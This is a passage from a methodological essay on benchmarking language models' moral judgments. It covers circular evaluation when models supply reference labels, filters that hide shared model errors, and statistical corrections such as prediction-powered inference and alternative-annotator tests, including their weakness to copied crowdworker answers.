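Those results all come from factual questions, summaries, translation and general chatbot tasks. Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't apply directly to moral verdicts, because when the only choices are "wrong" and "not wrong", two models that both disagree with the reference label must give the same answer. The relevant comparison for moral verdicts is whether the models disagree with the reference on the same items.

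In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) chose 500 items from ETHICS, collected new verdicts from three people per item, and asked seven models the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of items. They matched one another on 91.2%.

If the three models had disagreed with the human majority independently of one another, any two of them would have matched on only about 80% of items. The observed agreement rate implies that two models both disagreed with the majority on about 7% of items. So when one model disagreed with the majority, another given model did too about 61% of the time, compared with 11% if they had been independent.

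The effect on scores is nevertheless small. These models would average 91.2% instead of 88.6% if another leading model's labels were the reference. The gain is small partly because most of the items were fairly clear. But the three models' scores against human labels are within 0.6 points of each other, so even a modest share of labels from a related model could change their ranking. With 500 items, chance could also change it.

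Reasons differ far more than verdicts. When people and models judged an action wrong, they also chose which of ten principles explained the verdict, such as harm, truthfulness or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If one annotator chose truthfulness and promises for Dana's lie and another chose truthfulness and harm, the overlap would be one-third.

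| Pair compared | Average overlap in principles |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |
| Two leading models | 0.69 |

People don't agree much on principles either, so 0.35 isn't far below what we could expect. But if a benchmark's reference reasons came from a leading model, other leading models would score about twice as high as they do against people's reasons. Circular evaluation is therefore a much greater risk for tests of moral explanation than for tests of clear verdicts.

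*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) studied a related task, deciding whether a passage uses moral values to press a demand. Models agreed with one another more often on passages that did moralise (43%) than on those that didn't (24%), while people showed the reverse pattern (22% and 57%). The paper suggests that models rely more on surface cues, while people notice subtler ones. Outright conflict was uncommon here too, though. At least 80% of the models opposed at least 80% of the people on only 12 of the 150 passages in a test set.

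### Scenarios and filters that hide a shared weakness

Even if people supply every label, so that $\lambda$ is zero, a model can influence the score by writing the scenarios. Suppose the model being tested ignores family loyalty, so it gives the wrong verdict whenever loyalty decides the matter for people, but matches their verdicts on 90% of other scenarios. It would score 72% on a set of 100 scenarios if loyalty decided 20 of them. If a model with the same weakness wrote the set and loyalty decided only two, the tested model would score about 88%.

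Some evidence for this comes from outside morality. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, a model sometimes wrote a passage together with its own reference translation and sometimes wrote only the passage. Its translations were better when it had written both, which suggests that it had avoided passages it would translate badly. For Gemini, the error score on texts in Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia, fell from 8.5 to 2.7, but the change was small for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Yuan and colleagues attributed 18% of the self-made advantage in mathematics and 11% in language to the choice of questions, and most of the rest to labels. Those shares are rough because they used a model in place of human annotators for that part of the experiment. Nobody appears to have measured the effect for moral scenarios.

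Filtering scenarios after they are created can remove the evidence of a weakness that models share. Some researchers, including Naphade and colleagues, keep only dilemmas on which a panel of models disagrees. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to models from five companies, and all five gave the same verdict on 79, which such a rule would discard. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08, against 0.78 for the full set).

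A disagreement filter would keep those 21 items and remove the other 79, including any on which the five models unanimously opposed most people. Madur collected no human verdicts, so it isn't known whether there were any. The remaining items could still help researchers tell models apart, but they couldn't show where models as a group differ from people.

Filters based on performance have a similar problem. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that generates questions about data recorded over time, rejects a question template if weaker models outscore stronger ones on it. That is sensible when questions have right answers, because such a result suggests a faulty question. In a moral dataset, the same result could mean that the stronger models have moved further from people's views, which researchers would want to find.

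The system also uses separate model families for its main roles, and *DoGMaTiQ* relies on a similar defence. Using separate families should reduce a model's preference for text from related models. It does less to reduce shared errors, because Kim and colleagues found that most of these also occur between models from different companies.

### When agreement between models is harmless

When models agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong, since three annotators are a small sample. In Machidon and colleagues' data, any two people gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, which implies that about 18% of items had a two-to-one vote. The models departed together from the reference on only about 7% of items, so all of these could have been items with two-to-one votes, where one different annotator might have reversed the label.

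If 60% of the population would call an action wrong, a majority of three randomly chosen people would still say "not wrong" 35% of the time. A model that predicted the population's majority on 90% of such items would supply better labels than the three people did, and other models would deserve credit for agreeing with it. Models could be this accurate because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but they learned from much the same writing, so their agreement with one another can't establish that they are. A researcher could find out by asking 50 new people about the items on which the models agree with each other but not with the reference labels. If most of the new answers match the models' answers, the original labels were probably wrong.

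Some tests avoid the problem because they don't need human labels for comparison. Madur gave each model ten pairs of scenarios, with each pair describing the same situation in different words. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs. He also tested sets of scenarios that varied details such as the nationality or age of the people involved. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict within three of ten sets with its reasoning mode off, and within one with it on. Ten sets are too few for a firm conclusion about reasoning. But if the varied detail shouldn't matter morally, the inconsistency is a fault regardless of how people would have judged the scenarios.

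Naphade and colleagues' test of self-prediction doesn't need a human reference either, because it compares a model's immediate prediction of its own choices with the choices it made over ten runs of step-by-step reasoning. Such tests only measure whether a model is consistent and can predict itself, and a model could do both perfectly while disagreeing with nearly everyone about Dana.

### What a benchmark would have to disclose

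Readers need to know where the labels came from to apply the formula. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, shows that this information is easy to publish. It reports that people produced 65.5% of the revised answers in its development and test sets, a DeepSeek model produced 22.5%, and a GLM model from Zhipu produced 12.0%. For the questions, the human share was only 18.7%.

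With several labelling models, the formula gains a term for each:

$$S = \Big(1-\sum_k \lambda_k\Big)h + \sum_k \lambda_k m_k$$

If another DeepSeek model matched the DeepSeek answers 20 percentage points more often than it matched the human answers, its score would be 4.5 points too high (0.225 × 20).

The total share alone is enough to set a lower limit on agreement with people. The worst case is that the tested model matched every model-written label, which gives

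$$h \ge \frac{S-\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

If models produced 20% of the labels, a score of 85% means that the scored model agreed with at least 81% of the human labels. With the 34.5% share in *RPC-Bench*, the same score would mean that it agreed with at least 77%.

For a moral benchmark, a reader would need several kinds of information:

| What the makers publish | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
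| The origin of each scenario and label, with the model's name and version | The share from each labeller, and whether a tested model is related to it |
| Whether annotators saw suggestions first, and how often they rejected them | Whether labels listed as human may partly be a model's |
| Every annotator's vote | Which labels one or two chatbot answers could have reversed |
| The filtering rule, the models behind it and the discarded items | Whether the filter removed cases where models agree against people |
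| The platform, the date and any measures against chatbot use | A plausible range for undisclosed use |
| Each tested model's answer to each item | Its agreement with human and model labels separately |

Goel and colleagues call for the release of models' answers to individual items, which developers often withhold. If a dataset's makers also mark the origin of every label, readers can score a model on the human labels alone, without the formula, provided the items with human labels aren't much easier or harder than the rest.

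A model's share of the labeling is hardest to measure when it suggests labels to human annotators. In Schroeder and colleagues' New York data, the overlap between GPT-4's suggestions and the majority labels rose from 40% to between 81% and 87% when annotators were shown the suggestions. If annotators either decided independently or simply copied GPT-4, then GPT-4 supplied 68% to 78% of the decisions on the labels it proposed. If the documentation recorded only who entered each label, GPT-4's share would appear to be zero. To estimate the share properly, the dataset's makers would need a control sample labeled without suggestions.

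Undisclosed chatbot use by crowdworkers also has to be converted from a share of votes to a share of labels, because each label combines several votes. For example, if each label is the majority of five votes and chatbots that always answer "not wrong" cast 10% of the votes, the effect on an item that 60% of people would call wrong is the same as if chatbots had produced 16% of the labels. On an item that 95% of people would call wrong, the equivalent share is only 2%.

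When a dataset's makers disclose nothing about model use, a reader can still calculate what share of the labels would have to come from a model to reverse a ranking, then judge whether that share is plausible. In the example of models A and B, it was 25%. Verdicts that Prolific workers gave by clicking are very unlikely to contain that much chatbot output, but 25% would be a low estimate for a dataset whose annotators reviewed a model's suggestions.

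## Combining a small human sample with many model labels

A researcher who can't afford human judgments for a whole dataset can have a model label everything and have people judge a small random sample. The sample shows how far the model's labels differ from people's, and she corrects the overall result by that difference. This gives a sound estimate even if the model is badly biased, but only if people really made the judgments in the sample.

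### Correcting the model's average

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general method, which adapts an older technique from survey sampling. Suppose a researcher has short descriptions of 10,000 acts and wants to know what share of them people would call wrong.

1. A model labels all 10,000 acts and calls 62% of them wrong.
2. The researcher draws 200 acts at random, and people judge them without seeing the model's labels.
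3. On those 200 acts, people say "wrong" 8 percentage points less often than the model.
4. She adds that difference, −8 points, to the model's 62% and gets 54%.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the model's label (1 for "wrong", 0 for "not wrong"), $Y$ is the human label, $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 200.

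The model's labels help show whether the 200 acts were typical. Suppose people called 57% of them wrong and the model called 65% of them wrong. A researcher with only the human labels would report 57%. But the model called only 62% of the full set wrong, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many bad acts. The formula therefore lowers the estimate by three points, to 54%.

The standard error is

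$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the differences between model and human labels, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the model's labels. Suppose the model alone said "wrong" on 24 of the 200 acts and people alone did on 8. The standard error is then about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 59.5%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 comparisons, so having the model label another million acts would hardly narrow it.

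Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how good the model is, but they assume that the human-judged items come from the same population as the rest and that the model didn't learn from the human labels for those items. A researcher who adjusts her prompt until the model matches people on the 200 acts breaks the second assumption. The model will then differ less from people on those acts than on the other 9,800, so the correction will be too small.

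### How much the model's labels add

The gain depends on how often the model disagrees with people. The table shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points, with the 8-point difference and the 200 human labels held fixed.

| Acts on which the model and people disagree | Human labels alone | With the correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | ±6.9 | ±3.9 | ±3.7 |
| 16% | ±6.9 | ±5.5 | ±5.1 |
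| 30% | ±6.9 | ±7.6 | ±6.4 |

In the last row, the simple correction does worse than ignoring the model. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the human and model averages on the sample, and $\bar f_N$ is the model's average on all items. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weights for the three rows are about 0.85, 0.69 and 0.40.

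In Machidon and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority 88.9% of the time. At that rate, if people judge about half of real moral items to be morally wrong, 200 human majority labels combined with 10,000 labels from the model would be roughly as precise as 430 human labels. This gain is useful, but it only about doubles the effective size of the human sample, and it would be smaller on more contested items.

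A researcher can work out in advance how many human labels she needs. In the example with 16% disagreement, a margin of error of three points requires about 730 human labels with the simple correction and 1,060 without the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for such planning.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an overview of the method, cites the "mixed subjects design" of Broska, Howes and van Loon, which treats language models as "potentially informative observations".

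The correction adjusts averages and similar summaries, but not individual labels. The researcher knows that people would call about 54% of the acts wrong, but she doesn't know which of the model's labels to change, so she can't use this method to turn 10,000 model labels into reference labels.

She can use it to correct a benchmark score, however. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, model B agreed with the labelling model on 95% of items but with people on only 75%. On a human-judged sample, the researcher would find this gap of about 20 points and subtract it from 95%, which gives the right score of about 75%. With only 200 human-judged items, that score would still be uncertain by more than five points either way, so ranking two similar models takes a much larger human sample.

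### Sending people the contested items

A simple random sample spends most of the human effort on clear cases, where the model is usually right. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, offer a more flexible method called design-based supervised learning. They designed it for studies that relate labels to other facts, such as whether people judge a lie more harshly when the victim is a relative. The researcher chooses the probability $\pi_i$ that item $i$ goes to human annotators. These probabilities can differ between items, but she must know them and none can be zero. She then replaces each label with

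$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and any other useful information, and $R_i$ is 1 if people judged the item and 0 if they didn't. To keep the prediction independent of the label it is compared with, she fits it on human labels from other items.

The formula can give an act a value that makes no sense as a verdict on that act, even when the total for the group is correct. Suppose the prediction is 1 ("wrong") for 50 acts that people would all call "not wrong" (0), and each act has a one-in-50 chance of human review. On average, people review one of them. In that case, the 49 unreviewed acts keep the value 1, the reviewed act gets 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49, and the total is zero, as it should be.

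For moral data, the researcher could have people label 10% of the acts that a model predicts will be divisive and 1% of the rest. Dillion and colleagues found that models can identify many of the contested scenarios even when they can't predict the ratings well. Sampling the predicted divisive acts more heavily should make the estimate more precise if the model's errors are concentrated among them.

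Egami and colleagues also simulated using a model's labels without correction. Although 90% of the labels were right, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then estimated how common each category was in 17 real datasets, using an older open model, Flan-UL2, and 100 human labels per dataset. On misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, its uncorrected estimate was off by nine points. The correction removed this bias and reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On hate speech, where the model was right only 36% of the time, the correction kept the model's mistakes from distorting the estimate, but the typical error was 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.7 for the human labels alone.

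### When the choice of model decides the finding

Without a correction, a study's conclusion can depend on which model the researcher used and how she worded the prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as detecting hate speech or political ideology, with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only the human labels or only the model labels showed a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

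The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Random guessing would have been wrong about 62% of the time. GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall error rate, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where none existed. It missed 32% of the real differences and reversed another 4%.

A dishonest researcher could usually get the result she wanted by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68% of the real differences, some combination reversed the direction. Using only the seven best models reduced the 94% to 70%. The style of the prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, had little effect on the error rate. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in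 advance and report every combination they try.

These percentages partly reflect a strict definition of error. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels gave 0.06, the conclusion counted as wrong even if the two estimates were nearly identical. Wrong conclusions were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred for clear effects. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate models generally made fewer errors, so current models probably do better. However, the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and in a moral dataset those would include many of the cases where the choice of model matters most.

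Adding human labels helped only if the researchers corrected for the model's errors or left its labels out. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. One correction method lowered the rate to the intended 5%, but corrected analyses missed more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. This comparison overstates the mixture's advantage, because the mixture detects more real differences partly by counting thousands of unreliable labels as certain.

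More surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average (about 20%) than combining the same labels with a model's and correcting for the model's errors. Egami and colleagues found that their correction usually improved on human labels alone, though only slightly when the model was poor. Baumann and colleagues' average includes many tasks that models did badly, which may explain much of the difference. Researchers should therefore check on their own sample that adding the model's labels narrows the confidence interval before relying on them.

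### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some researchers would rather show that a model is good enough to use without correction. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the others.

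Annotators A, B and C labeled Dana's item "wrong", and D and E labeled it "not wrong". Suppose the model labels it "wrong" too. If we leave E out, the model's label matches three of the remaining four and E's matches one, so the model wins. If we leave A out, the model's label and A's each match two of the remaining four, so they tie.

The researcher repeats this for every item and every annotator, then calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares. The model beats the annotator if its share exceeds the annotator's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, by a statistically significant margin. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

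The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can pass even if it loses outright on more items than it wins, as long as the gap is clearly below 20 percentage points. The allowance can decide the result. In their analysis of four models on ten datasets, the models nearly always failed with an allowance below 0.05 and nearly always passed with one above 0.3.

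With the suggested allowances and some form of prompting, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets. The dataset most relevant to moral advice contains expert ratings of replies to questions from queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed on the dataset as a whole, but when Calderon and colleagues tested the ten rating questions separately, every model failed on four of them, including whether a reply seemed authentic and whether it suited the teenager's mental state. A researcher who pooled verdicts, motives and severity ratings into one moral test could miss similar failures.

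The test is also poorly suited to contested items. If the model's verdict on Dana had been "not wrong", it would have tied with all five annotators. When A, B or C is left out, the remaining four split evenly, and when D or E is left out, the model's verdict matches the missing person's. So a model can't lose on a three-to-two vote, whichever side it takes. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, it can lose only on items where all three agree.

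Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test always gives the majority vote, or the average if the labels are ratings. A model that never expressed a minority view could therefore get a perfect score. They acknowledge the problem and suggest giving more weight to minority opinions in subjective tasks, but they don't test this on moral data. Baumann and colleagues also compared the test's results with their own and found that passing it doesn't guarantee that a study's conclusions will hold.

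The original test needs the same annotators to judge many of the same items, which is rare in large crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls noticeably. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

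### If the human sample contains copied answers

All these methods assume that the human labels are human. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the 200 "human" labels came from workers who copied the same model's answers. On those acts the difference between the human and model labels is zero, so the expected correction shrinks from its true size $\Delta$ to

$$(1-c)\,\Delta$$

If $c$ is 25%, the 8-point correction shrinks to 6 points and the estimate rises from 54% to 56%. If the workers used a different chatbot, the copied labels would reflect the difference between the two models, which is often smaller than the difference between a model and people.

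The copied answers also make the estimate look more precise, because they reduce the number of disagreements. The table gives the typical result for two sample sizes.

| Human sample | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels, all human | 54% | 48.5–59.5% |
| 200 labels, a quarter copied | 56% | 51.2–60.8% |
| 2,000 labels, all human | 54% | 52.0–56.0% |
| 2,000 labels, a quarter copied | 56% | 54.2–57.8% |

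In the last row, the interval no longer contains the right answer, because buying more labels of the same quality narrowed it around a wrong estimate.

The damage would be greater if the annotators saw the model's suggestions. In Schroeder and colleagues' New York data, GPT-4 supplied an estimated 68% to 78% of the decisions on the labels it proposed. If the same happened in the human sample here, only about 2 of the 8 points would remain. Annotators should therefore judge the sample without suggestions, even if the rest of the project uses them.

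The annotator test is even easier to fool. Suppose one of three annotators copies every answer from the model under test. When the other two both disagree with the model, the copied answer keeps the vote from being unanimous, so the model can't lose on any item. It would pass even if it contradicted both real annotators every time.

Design-based supervised learning has the same weakness, and Egami and colleagues warn that it can be sensitive to errors in the labels it treats as correct. No formula can detect copied answers from the labels alone, because a copied answer looks the same as an honest answer that agrees with the model.

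### Where to spend money on verified judgments

Whether verified judgments, such as those from live video sessions, are worth their higher cost depends on how much copying the researcher expects. Buying more ordinary labels leaves the bias of $c\Delta$ in place, so however many she buys, she would do better with a verified sample larger than

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{(c\,\Delta)^2}$$

In the running example, that is about 380 verified labels if a quarter of the ordinary labels are copied, and 2,400 if a tenth are. If only 2% are copied, the number is 60,000, more than the whole dataset.

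For clicked verdicts on Prolific, where 1% or 2% seems the best guess, verification would therefore improve this estimate very little, and the money would be better spent on more ordinary labels. The case for verification is much stronger for written reasons, labels from MTurk, and any sample whose annotators may have seen a model's suggestions. It is also stronger when the model differs greatly from people, because the bias grows with $\Delta$.

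A researcher who doesn't know the rate of copying could start with about 200 verified judgments on randomly chosen acts and have ordinary crowdworkers judge the same acts. If the crowd's labels are clearly closer to the model's than the verified judgments are, copying is one possible reason, and she should rely on the verified sample. A sample of this size would reveal heavy copying. It could easily miss a rate of a few percent, but a rate that low would matter little here.

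### Choosing whose judgments to sample

A correction moves the model's average towards the answers of the people in the human sample, whoever they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the 1.75 million judgments behind Delphi came mostly from educated crowdworkers in the United States. If the 200 labels come from a similar group, the 54% describes only that group's views, however narrow the confidence interval is. Verifying participants by video call can narrow the group further, since people willing to discuss moral questions on a call may differ from those who aren't.

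A researcher can estimate the moral judgments of several populations by drawing a human sample from each and correcting the model's labels separately for each one. With 200 judgments from each of ten countries, the researcher would need 2,000 human judgments, but the model would need to label the acts only once. The method suits this task because a model's errors can differ greatly from one country to another.

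Researchers who combine results from different groups have to decide how much weight to give each group. Suppose people in one country would call 54% of the acts wrong and people in another 74%. The combined figure is 64% if the countries count equally, but 59% if they count by population and the first has three times as many people. The same choice arises within a single sample if annotators from minority groups get extra weight, as Calderon and colleagues suggest. The data don't determine the weights, so researchers need a moral or political reason for choosing them.
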